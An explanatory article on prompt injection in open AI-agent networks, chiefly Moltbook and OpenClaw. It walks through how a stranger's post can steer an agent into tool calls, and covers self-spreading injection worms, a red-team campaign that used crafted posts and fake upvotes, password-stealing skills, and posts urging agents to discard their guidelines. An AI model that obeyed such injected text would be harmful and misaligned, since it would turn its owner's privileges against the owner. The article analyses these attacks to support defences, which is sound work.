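# Input sanitisation and authentication in open multi-agent communication systems

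## How one agent's text can take control of another

Input sanitisation and authentication are two ways of protecting AI agents that read messages from strangers. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as email, files or a web service, with little human supervision. On an open platform, agents of unrelated owners can join and exchange free-form text without prior agreement, and any of that text may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent that reads it. Authentication establishes who or what sent a message. Sanitisation changes or blocks the message so that it cannot carry harmful instructions. A designer can also leave the message unchanged and limit its effects. All three defences are needed because of the way a language model processes text.

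### One stream of text

A model's only input at any moment is the text in its context window. For an agent, this text includes the owner's request, the developer's standing instructions, the model's own earlier output and whatever its tools have retrieved, such as web pages, emails and strangers' posts. All of it reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and the model only predicts what comes next.

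Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the wishes of the person it works for. In the direct form, a user types the text, usually to get round rules that a developer has set. In the indirect form, the text arrives in something the model reads. The term dates from 2022. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect form a year later in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), pointing out that everyone had so far assumed the attacker was the user. They planted instructions in content that a model was likely to retrieve, and showed that this worked against real products, including the chat assistant in Microsoft's Bing. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program. They also foresaw that injected text could spread like a computer worm, through assistants that both read and send email.

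Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they only predict the next token and have no internal separation between data and instructions to enforce. If this is right, prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has.

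Developers wrap each piece of text in role tags, which label it as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and train the model to treat tool output as information and never as an order. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether those labels survive inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag was in force. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. The passages of private reasoning scored 85% as "reasoning" with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. They scored 85% again when the whole conversation was tagged as user text, because the model was identifying the source of the text by its style.

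In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the target to do what the attacker wants) rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Simple injections mostly failed in a separate test by Ye and colleagues, with 0 to 2% succeeding against every model but one. They attribute such resistance to memory of familiar attacks, which would not help against new ones. Their models date from 2025, so the mechanism is a more durable finding than the rates, which may not hold for current systems.

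*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) explains why the usual markers cannot enforce a separation between instructions and data. A token's position does not guarantee who wrote it, and an attacker can imitate the tags because they belong to the same vocabulary as everything else. The paper leaves open the possibility that a model could attach to each token a label of origin that no text can alter, and carry it through every layer of the network. An early design called ASIDE goes in this direction by giving instructions and data different numerical forms from the start. The flaw therefore lies in how developers build current models, and a different architecture might remove it.

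Even a perfect label of a text's origin would not settle the harder question of whether the agent should comply with it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That line is content to describe if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, so the agent can't tell from the wording alone whether to comply.

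### Moltbook and OpenClaw

The best-known open platform for agents is Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where agents post, comment and vote, and people may watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Moltbook has millions of registered accounts because its early checks on who could open one were weak.

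Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. It runs continuously on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes its three main parts. A gateway manages connections and runs the tools. Skills are text files that explain how to do particular tasks. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and has it work through a checklist. OpenClaw needs broad permissions to be of much use, and even in version 2.0, released in August 2026, owners must switch on the sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code.

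### From a stranger's post to a tool call

Suppose an owner wants her OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook. She sends it a link to a skill file on Moltbook's server, a process Willison (2026) described in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the launch. The agent downloads the file, registers an account and adds an item to its own checklist telling it to fetch another file from Moltbook at regular intervals and follow the instructions in it. (The interval is four hours or more in the version Willison copied and 30 minutes in the one Zerhoudi and colleagues quote.) From then on, a stranger's post can travel as follows.

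1. The heartbeat fires. The agent fetches Moltbook's file, which directs it to check the feed.
2. The feed arrives as text. It includes a stranger's post about houseplants, which ends by suggesting that agents put a weekly watering reminder in their owners' calendars.
3. OpenClaw places the post in the context window, alongside the owner's instructions and the checklist.
4. The model predicts what comes next. Usually that would be a comment, or nothing. This time it is a request to the calendar tool.
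5. The gateway carries out the request using the owner's login, and the calendar accepts it because the login is valid.

The next day the owner finds a reminder to water her plants. She has no plants.

The attacker reached her calendar through her agent's privileges, without breaking in or stealing a password. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when it uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The harm depends on what those privileges are. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) notes that whoever controls the agent's behaviour may inherit all the permissions the owner has granted, which for a personal assistant can include access to the inbox and files and the power to run commands. If the agent now posts a comment about its new reminder, other agents will take that comment as input, so a single injection can spread through a network without the attacker doing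 anything more.

Changes to Moltbook's own files provide a natural experiment in how readily agents obey the text they fetch. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of those files and found six changes to the instructions over 40 days. When Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat file at the start of March, daily posts fell by half. Yet general advice in the same files, such as a request to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until Moltbook made it an explicit step in the checklist. Text from someone else's server thus steered agents in large numbers, but they did not act on everything they read. Most agents would probably ignore the houseplant suggestion, but an attacker whose text reaches many thousands of them needs only a few to comply. Whoever controls Moltbook's server therefore has more influence over agents than anyone posting on the forum, and Willison worried from the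 start about what would happen if the site's owner turned malicious or someone hacked the site.

### Agents of different organisations, and closed systems

Companies face the same problem in a more formal setting. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a common language that lets one organisation's agent hand work to another's. Google introduced it in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation two months later; it reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website's *a2a agent cards*. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes its users as independent and "potentially opaque" systems, which need to discover each other's abilities, agree on a format and manage tasks together. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, "opaque" means that the caller gets a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task and progress reports, but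 not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An airline's agent might send a travel agency's agent a confirmation written by a model that nobody at the agency can inspect, and that confirmation enters the receiving agent's context window like any other text.

In a closed system, one designer chooses every agent, writes their instructions and decides which of them may talk to each other. Many research simulations are closed. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the designers of these simulations give the agents goals, memory and a social setting, whereas Moltbook's agents run on a minimal loop of instructions, with no lasting memory between sessions and no goals of their own. The designer of a closed system knows every agent and can change any of them, but closing the system does not alone make it safe, because an agent may still read a poisoned web page or email.

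Some plans fall in between. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta wants to connect "billions of Muses", its own agents, in one large network (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*). How the agents would work together is still unclear. Meta would supply all of them, but each would work for a different person and read that person's emails and documents, which Meta would not have chosen.

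### Why agents want instructions from strangers

Strangers' instructions are dangerous, but agents that ignored them all would lose a large part of what they come for. In one of the most discussed early posts on Moltbook, an agent described a skill it had built to turn emailed newsletters into podcasts. Its owner, a family doctor, wanted to listen to a daily medical newsletter on the way to work. The post received 2,413 upvotes and 76,384 comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Another agent whose owner gets a similar newsletter can benefit from the post only by doing what it describes.

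Such posts are common. Chen and colleagues classed 14.8% of posts in Moltbook's first eleven days as procedural, meaning tutorials, guides and accounts of things built, and 18.3% in a later week. In the first period these posts drew more comments on average than any other kind. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that a similar share, 18.4% of 39,026 posts, contained language that urges action. Both measures are crude because they rely on word lists. Manik and Wang counted any post that contained even one word such as "should" or "run". Both studies measure how much instruction was posted, and neither shows that any agent followed it.

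Skills are an even more direct route to control, because an owner who installs one wants the agent to follow it. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) counted at least 5,705 skills on ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw. In a widely read Moltbook post that Chen and colleagues reproduce, an agent warned that one of 286 skills scanned claimed to report the weather but was stealing passwords and keys. To the agent reading them, the podcast skill and the weather skill both look like helpful directions from a stranger.

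Web browsers face a similar risk because they run code from strangers on nearly every page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares the two and identifies two protections that agents lack. A browser can usually identify the address a script came from, and it confines the script so that it cannot reach the rest of the computer. For an agent, the origin of an instruction is hard to establish, and confinement is missing or unreliable.

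### What "open" can mean, and what the defences do

The word "open" covers three freedoms that a platform can grant separately. (The division is a working one, introduced here and not standard in the field.)

- **Freedom to join:** anyone may bring an agent, without the consent of those already present.
- **Freedom to write:** a message may contain any text at all.
- **Freedom to act:** an agent may do what a message proposes, using whatever tools it has.

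Moltbook's OpenClaw agents can join, write freely and use tools with few limits. Two companies that connect their agents through A2A can require a login to restrict who joins and still let the agents write freely to each other. A platform could also let any agent join and write any text, but require its tools to be switched off. The podcast post would then lose most of its value.

Each defence addresses a different freedom, and authentication addresses the freedom to join. Chang and colleagues describe an email that asks for details of a company's stock market flotation. This may be a routine request if a colleague sent it but an attack if an outsider did, so the recipient has to know which before doing anything else. Authorisation comes next and determines what an authenticated party may do or ask for. An airline's agent, once identified, might have permission to change a booking but not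 to read the customer's inbox.

Sanitisation acts on the text of a message, through either filtering or format conversion. Filtering is meant to detect injected instructions and remove or block them. A good filter would delete the closing suggestion from the houseplant post and keep the advice on watering. Format conversion reduces a message to a fixed set of checked fields, here perhaps the plant's name and the number of days between waterings, and discards the rest, without having to detect injected instructions.

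The podcast post is harder for both to handle. A filter that removes directions addressed to agents may well remove the useful ones, and a fixed set of fields cannot convey a skill that the designer of the fields did not anticipate. Authentication would let the post through intact, but it would also let the weather skill through if a known account had published it.

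## How much hostile content open agent networks carry

Estimates of the share of Moltbook posts that are hostile range from about 1% to 18%, depending on what researchers counted. Nearly all of these figures measure posted text. A post can do damage only if an agent reads it and complies, and even compliance may be harmless. Posting, reading, compliance and harm therefore need separate evidence, and there is far more evidence about posting than about the rest.

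### What attackers post

*When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), examined 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, published in Moltbook's first seventeen days. A language model classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful. It labelled 3.7% of all posts toxic (harassment and insults) and 12.88% manipulative (covert pressure, such as false authority or urgency). It labelled 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, malicious, meaning explicit exploitation such as scams, credential theft or destructive commands. The other harmful posts, 0.22% of the total, got no specific label.

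Reviewers checked about 400 posts by hand. They judged the benign, toxic and malicious labels reliable, but disagreed most often over the manipulative label, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. Manipulative posts make up 70% of the posts counted as harmful, so the 18% figure depends mostly on the least reliable label. The malicious label is more reliable because a cybersecurity specialist also checked flagged posts for signs of a technical threat.

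10a Labs identified 74 classes of behaviour in the malicious posts. Some posts promoted skills from unknown sources or asked for passwords and keys. Others urged agents to run commands on their owners' computers, or to send their model traffic through an outsider's server, whose operator could then read every prompt and alter the replies. The two largest groups were a trading-signal scam and predictions of civilisational collapse, each posted by two accounts and neither aimed at hijacking agents. Harmful posts often appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools, where an agent would look for useful skills.

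A single operator can flood the forum. On 31 January, two accounts, probably under the same control, published 7,179 posts in two campaigns, about a sixth of all the posts that 10a Labs counted as harmful. They published 4,999 of these in one minute. One campaign consisted of 1,884 posts with a prompt injection that instructed agents to upvote and follow. The largest group of malicious posts has only about 200 members, so the classifier apparently labelled most of this campaign "manipulative" rather than malicious. The 1.48% figure is therefore a poor guide to the number of injection attempts.

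Riegler and Gautam (2026) did count injections in an earlier report, *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*. They collected 19,802 posts during the forum's first 72 hours, a little under half of the total at the time, and found that 506 (2.6%) contained embedded instructions meant to manipulate AI readers. Their appendix explains how they scored sentiment and spam but not how they identified injections. Their sample includes only 60 posts from the worst offender, one of the two accounts behind the flood. 10a Labs later found 1,884 injection posts from those two accounts on a single day, so the 72-hour count must have missed many, either because the collection was partial or because it ended too early.

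### Why the counts differ

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used the same public archive as Riegler and Gautam, but covered nine days and included comments. They searched for text patterns typical of seven kinds of attack and got 15,915 matches. Only 3.7% of these, fewer than 600, were classed as prompt injection. Most (61.5%) were classed as "API injection", meaning ready-made commands for a website's programming interface. Riegler and Gautam had counted posts with such commands as prompt injections, so the same text could be classified differently in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues also use the prompt injection label loosely. One of their examples is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code to exploit it, which is closer to a bug report than to a hidden instruction.

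| Source | Text examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, malicious only | 228,684 posts, 17 days | Explicit exploitation, including ordinary scams | 1.48% |
| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802 posts, 3 days | Embedded instructions aimed at AI readers | 2.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, 9 days | Matches for any of seven attack patterns | 3–4% |
| 10a Labs, all harmful | 228,684 posts, 17 days | The malicious posts plus insults and manipulative rhetoric | 18.28% |
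| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Any wording that urges action | 18.4% |

The two figures near 18% agree by coincidence. Manik and Wang's word list flags harmless tutorials and would miss an attack phrased as a polite observation, so their figure doesn't measure hostility. The more relevant range for text meant to exploit its readers is 1% to 4%. That range comes entirely from Moltbook's first seventeen days, when the rate was unstable. Zhang and colleagues saw it spike to 20% on the second day before it settled at around 4%. The range may not apply to the forum under Meta.

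### What agents read, and how they reply

None of these studies could log which posts each agent loaded. In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the security company Zenity Labs worked out the likely exposure from Moltbook's own files. On a default heartbeat, an agent fetched the 15 newest posts in its feed. Cryptocurrency spam was arriving every few seconds, so an ordinary post could drop off that list in less than a minute. The list of popular posts hardly changed. Some entries stayed at the top for more than 17 days, and agents reread them at every visit. A hostile post's reach might therefore range from almost no agents to most of the forum, so the share of posts that are hostile is a poor guide to what a typical agent encounters.

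The four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' data were all hostile, urging agents to "awaken" and throw off their guidelines. Attack posts scored six times as high as others on average, but this average is misleading because those four posts, with a combined score of about 2.8 million, account for more than half of it even if each of the 15,915 matches was a separate post. The highest score was 730,718, in a data set with 27,269 agents. Votes on that scale probably reflect manipulation of the voting system more than support for rebellion among agents.

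Replies give some idea of how agents respond to hostile posts. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 17.0% of replies to attack posts discussed them as philosophy, 7.5% warned others or reported the post, and 4.9% were compliant. Most of the rest were neutral. Manik and Wang sorted 5,712 comments by keyword and found that posts urging action drew a larger share of warnings than other posts did, and slightly fewer endorsements. Insults were rare on both kinds of post. Manik and Wang interpret this pattern as an early form of social regulation, but there may be a simpler explanation. Their method counts a comment as a warning if it contains a word such as "risky" or "unsafe", and agents may use those words whenever they discuss commands or software.

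Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a post that tried to attract votes by claiming it was already popular. Commenters explained to each other why the trick worked. Under another post, which tried to get agents to build a tool for transferring cryptocurrency, commenters analysed the attack and warned others not to process the post. Such comments help only if an agent reads them before acting on the post, and anyone can add comments saying the post is safe.

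### Agents that complied

An agent's reply agreeing to a post's instructions is weak evidence that it followed them, because agents can agree and do nothing, or act without replying. Neither Manik and Wang nor 10a Labs measured whether any agent carried out an instruction.

Zenity Labs ran a field test on the agent forum Moltbook. Its researchers first published a post that drew a few votes, comments and visits, then a modified version that drew no votes or comments. To find out what worked, they ran their own agents, on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models, against a copy of Moltbook's feed with test posts added. The agents largely ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. Posts that read like ordinary contributions did better, especially on subjects close to an agent's own workings. The researchers then published many variants on the real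 forum from several accounts, each with a link to a harmless page of their own, and upvoted them to make them look credible. (Zenity cast 14 of the 35 upvotes on one example.) In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 network addresses in over 70 countries.

This is good evidence that a stranger's posts can steer many agents at once, but it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many agents read the posts without opening the link. The number of addresses is also an imperfect measure of the number of agents, and Zenity itself refers to "hundreds" of active agents in its conclusion. Most importantly, opening a link is a mild request that an agent might fulfil during normal browsing, and one that does might still refuse to send money or run a command. The visit still matters because the linked page gives the attacker a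 second attempt, with as much space as they like.

### Harm

The step from compliance to damage is the least documented. Zenity Labs says that nobody had verified whether the cryptocurrency attacks it saw succeeded. *Inside the OpenClaw Ecosystem*, by the identity security company Permiso, describes injection attempts but does not report that any of them worked. Permiso had a threat-hunting agent post warnings on Moltbook, and injection attempts arrived in the replies almost immediately, including an instruction for the agent to delete its own account. Permiso then tracked several accounts that ran such campaigns, two of which shared a cryptocurrency wallet.

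Permiso found more direct evidence of possible harm on ClawHub, the skill registry, where two malicious skills from one group had 377 downloads between them and were still available when Permiso examined them. A download does not prove a theft, but an owner who installs a skill wants the agent to follow it. Zhang and colleagues found 572 strings in posts and comments that looked like access keys, which is another possible sign of harm. They did not establish how many were real or whether an attack had exposed them.

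None of these studies traces a loss to a stranger's post on Moltbook. Losses may have been rare. Researchers who could see only the forum may also have missed them, because a hijacked agent sends the email or runs the command from its owner's computer.

### Spread from agent to agent

Greshake and colleagues predicted in 2023 that injected text could spread like a worm. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) built a simple version in simulation, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which have long been superseded. The injected text included an instruction for each agent to copy it into its own output. When agents passed work along a chain and saw only part of the conversation, ordinary injections had trouble spreading past two agents, but self-copying ones could continue down the chain.

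The same study simulated small towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent compromised from the start. Each agent stored memories and recalled the three that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. When the injected text raised its own importance score, it spread through a town of ten in about five rounds and a town of twenty in about six. When it didn't, the agents soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out. How far an injection spreads therefore depends on what agents remember as well as how readily they comply.

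More recent work shows that the danger persists with newer models. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated test network and succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. In further experiments, the attack passed through as many as five agents in a row.

The evidence that content spreads from agent to agent on Moltbook is anecdotal. Zenity Labs noticed other agents republishing variations of its test posts. Long chains of transmission seem unlikely in the comments, because Zhang and colleagues found that 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post and no thread went deeper than four levels. But an attacker hardly needs a chain, because one post can reach thousands of agents directly.

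A robotics experiment helps separate these two routes. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) reports 252 trials in a simulated kitchen, where a planner built on GPT-4o-mini directed up to three robots. In the trials on spread, one robot's observations contained a planted instruction to break a mug and an egg. By default, the planner put every robot's observations into one prompt and chose all their actions in a single call to the model. With two robots, called Alice and Bob, text planted in Alice's observations made Bob carry out some of the breaking in all five runs. Text planted in Bob's observations never affected Alice, whose observations came before Bob's in the prompt and whose action the model wrote before Bob's.

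The researchers then gave each robot its own call to the model. In a new comparison, an injection aimed at Alice affected Bob in three of five runs with the shared prompt and in none of five with separate calls. A text tailored to Bob's task later succeeded in one of five runs, through a memory the robots still shared. But when both robots saw the planted text, Bob complied every time with either setup.

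One developer controlled all of these robots, so they were not an open network, and the attack could pass from Alice to Bob because they shared a prompt. Moltbook's agents already have separate context windows, which protect against that route. Their situation is more like the trials in which both robots saw the text, where separation did not protect Bob. The samples are tiny and the model is old, but the reason for the result is general: isolating agents from each other does not protect an agent whose own input contains the attack.

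### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook is meant for posts by agents only, but researchers disagree about how much of its content agents write. Posts rarely show whether a person or an agent wrote them. An agent's owner can dictate a post word for word or submit one directly through the platform's API. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes how a security researcher joined by posing as a bot. For a few days, an exposed database also let anyone post as any agent.

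In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Li classed accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those with a value above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%). The other 29.9% fell in between. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced, including the agents' invented religion and their manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

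The timing method can err in both directions. A person can schedule dictated posts at exact intervals, as Zenity Labs points out, and an agent left to itself may post irregularly because little in the feed prompts it to post or because its owner's computer was off. Li checked the method against two other signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the owner's profile, but neither was significantly associated with irregular timing. Li concludes that the signs capture different kinds of human influence, but the results also don't confirm that timing captures any. Better support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward, 87.7% had irregular timing. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that they wrote the posts.

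There is less doubt that the worst accounts were following instructions. "They were instructed to have this behaviour," Riegler says in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from Simula, the Norwegian laboratory where he and Gautam work. 10a Labs takes a middle view of agents in general, saying that people write the files that set an agent's personality and rules, and the agent then produces posts and replies that nobody has individually approved.

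Whether a person or another model wrote a post makes little difference to the agent reading it, because the model receives the same tokens either way. The houseplant owner would have found the same reminder in her calendar. Human authorship matters much more to anyone trying to stop the attacks. If a few people are behind a large share of the hostile accounts, removing those people would do more than correcting misbehaving agents. The concentration of activity on Moltbook suggests that this may be the case. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, and Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts and numbered names, in 13.7% of agents.

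## Checking who stands behind an account

If a few people run many of the hostile accounts on an open platform, the platform can remove them only if it can tell which accounts are theirs. A check on an account might establish any of four things:

- an AI writes its posts;
- a known person or firm owns it;
- that owner has few other accounts;
- whoever is using its key did not steal it.

An account can pass some of these checks and fail others. A company with a thousand agents fails only the third, and a thief with a stolen key may appear to pass them all. None of the four covers what a message contains, so the stranger who posted about houseplants could pass them all and the post would be just as dangerous. The checks are useful because they can make attackers traceable and banned accounts harder to replace.

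### The owner's post on X

An agent joins Moltbook by sending the server one request, which needs no login. The server returns a link for the agent to pass to its owner and a key, a secret string that the agent must send with every later request. The owner then claims the agent by posting on X. Willison recorded no other step for the owner at launch, but Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe an email check.

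The claim shows that someone who controls an X account agreed to be named as the agent's owner, but it reveals little about who that person is. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked up the X accounts behind Moltbook's agents and found that the median account had no followers. Of these accounts, 98.8% still had the default picture, 71.1% had no biography either, and X had verified only 0.04%. An owner loses very little if such an account is banned.

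In June 2026 Moltbook listed 206,839 "human-verified" agents out of 2,895,874 registered, or 7.1%. Chen and colleagues describe linking an agent to a person as optional, which partly explains the low share. Most registered accounts also seem never to have been active, since *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found only 175,036 distinct agents that had posted or commented by 29 March. Nearly all agents that do post may have been claimed by an owner, since Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 agent profiles and found 106,916 different X accounts linked to them.

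The claim did not stop people from posting by hand through an agent's account, and in its first days the platform had no way to distinguish those posts from the agent's own.

### A puzzle for machines

Moltbook uses a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and keep people out. When an agent submits a post or comment, Moltbook may send back a short arithmetic problem written in words, with symbols scattered through the text. According to the instructions given to the agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), each problem has two numbers and one operation, the agent has five minutes to answer, and ten failures lead to suspension. A post stays hidden until its author solves the problem. Administrators and "trusted agents" are exempt, according to a copy of Moltbook's instruction file on skills.cat, a directory of agent skills.

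Moltbook probably introduced the puzzle in early February 2026, as 10a Labs's *When Agents Talk* reports, and documented it later. Zerhoudi and colleagues date it to 25 February, when a new version of Moltbook's skill file described it. But their data for the previous week include posts marked as verified (60.3%), pending (28.7%) and failed (10.9%), so the puzzle must have been in use by then. It was also in the news by 18 February.

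10a Labs points out that people can get past the puzzle by solving it themselves or passing it to a language model. Five minutes is plenty of time for either. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what a stricter test would need. It distinguishes people, scripts and agents by their ability to act, reason and remember, and proposes a time limit far longer than an agent needs but far shorter than a person needs. The paper also examines five other reverse CAPTCHAs, most of which set tasks such as computing a hash, a fixed scrambling of data. A ten-line script can do that without reasoning, so passing proves only that the visitor is automated.

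In a later paper, *Proof-of-Agentness*, two of the same researchers try to show only that a language model took part in an interaction (Xu and Li, 2026). Their server draws random facts, inserts them into a long story and computes the answer to a question about them. The visitor sees only the story and the question, so it has to work out the facts from the text. Eight language models answered 100 such challenges with 96.5% accuracy, using 1,647 tokens on average. The story templates must stay secret, because a script written for known templates could solve the challenges.

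Xu and Li are mainly concerned with cost. A script can submit junk almost for free, whereas a model has to use tokens on every challenge. This cost would discourage a careless spammer more than a determined one. On 31 January, one operator published 4,999 posts in a minute. At 1,647 tokens each, they would have needed about 8 million tokens, a small expense with a cheap model.

Even a perfect test of this kind would not show that an AI wrote a post, because a person can write the post and have a model solve the challenge. The test would also admit hostile agents, since they are AIs too. Browser Use, which makes software for agents that operate web browsers, built a reverse CAPTCHA for sign-ups but retired it in August 2026. According to Secilmis, in *Prove You Are a Robot*, the company now tells most users to create a key themselves and give it to their agent.

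### One and a half million keys

Moltbook recognises an agent by its API key alone. A copy of Moltbook's instruction file on ClawHub includes the line "Your API key is your identity" and a warning that anyone who obtains an agent's key can impersonate it. During Moltbook's first few days, anyone could obtain every agent's key.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a database credential in the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor's browser. Such credentials are often public by design, and are harmless as long as the database restricts what their holders may do. Moltbook's database had no such restrictions, so it exposed the login keys of 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to their owners' OpenAI accounts.

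Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive database tables, but Wiz's researchers could still edit any post on the forum, and changed one to prove it. An attacker could have inserted instructions into a post that thousands of agents already read, under the name of an account they had no reason to distrust. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of a thief using a well-known agent to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme.

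Moltbook closed the last of these holes about three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January. It then took the forum offline and reset every key, and Li dates the restart to 3 February. No published evidence shows that criminals used the database before then, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same flaw, so others may have too. The owner's claim on X gave no protection during this period. An agent stayed linked to its owner whoever was using its key, so the owner would have been blamed for an intruder's actions.

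### How many agents one person runs

In a Sybil attack, a single party runs many accounts that appear independent. On a forum for agents, such accounts can vote a hostile post up the rankings, reply that it is safe, and replace any account that moderators remove. Two sets of figures on Moltbook seem to contradict each other about how common this is.

Wiz found about 17,000 owners in Moltbook's database when the site was advertising 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people "operating fleets of bots". Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found almost exactly one agent per X account in their data. Only eight of the 106,916 accounts had more than one agent, and the researchers concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms.

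The two studies counted different things. Wiz divided the number of registered agents, including those that nobody had claimed or that had never posted, by the number of owners. Moltbook did not limit the rate of registration, so the total was easy to inflate. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his own agent register a million accounts. If those were among the 1.5 million, the average for everyone else falls to about 29, and even that is too high if many of the remaining accounts had no owner. The figure of 88 therefore shows that accounts were easy to create, but not how many agents a typical owner had.

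Zerhoudi and colleagues collected data until 9 March and considered only agents with a linked X account. They counted X accounts rather than people. Someone who wants 50 agents can open 50 X accounts, and the result would look much like what they found: one agent per account, with no picture, biography or followers. A rule allowing one agent per X account would produce the same pattern whether or not anyone was cheating. Their data therefore do not support the conclusion that there were no bot farms. There is some evidence against that conclusion, since 10a Labs traced the flood of 31 January to two accounts that probably had the same operator.

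Nobody outside Moltbook knows how many agents a typical owner has. Moltbook may not know either, because one person can easily get many email addresses and X accounts.

### What limits on accounts achieved

Moltbook has also restricted what new accounts can do. From 8 February, an agent could publish up to three posts and 20 comments and create one community in its first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the average number of actions agents took on their first day fell by 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96, and they cite this as evidence that hard limits work.

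The details make the cap look less effective. The average number of first-day posts hardly changed, falling from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the supposed maximum of three. Either Moltbook did not enforce the cap strictly or the researchers defined the first day differently. Nearly all the fall was in other actions, mainly comments, which dropped from about 29 per agent to less than one, more than a cap of 20 comments can explain. In the same week the forum shifted from discussion to bulk posting, with almost 149,000 new posts a day at the peak and fewer than 10,000 comments. Many of the newcomers were probably bulk posters that would not have commented anyway.

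A cap on each account also does little while new accounts are free. The number of new agents in the study's comparison rose from 24,478 before the cap to 68,629 after it. Multiplying these counts by the averages above gives about 93,000 first-day posts before the cap and 245,000 after it.

The evidence on the puzzle is even harder to interpret. In the week after 25 February, posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzle failed to reduce spam. But Moltbook, which had told agents to be very selective about following others, loosened that rule at the same time, and this may have encouraged more posting. The status labels also suggest that the puzzle was already running, in which case the figures don't compare the forum with and without it.

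Most of the additional posts may also have stayed hidden. The share of pending posts rose from 28.7% to 66.8%, while the share of verified ones fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. The number of verified posts rose only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. The published spam rate covers all posts, so most of the spam could have been in pending posts, which other agents would not see. A breakdown of spam by verification status would show whether the puzzle was working.

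### The platform as a trusted sender

All of these checks apply to the agents that post on Moltbook. Those agents carry out the instruction files they fetch from Moltbook, so they trust a sender they identify only by its web address.

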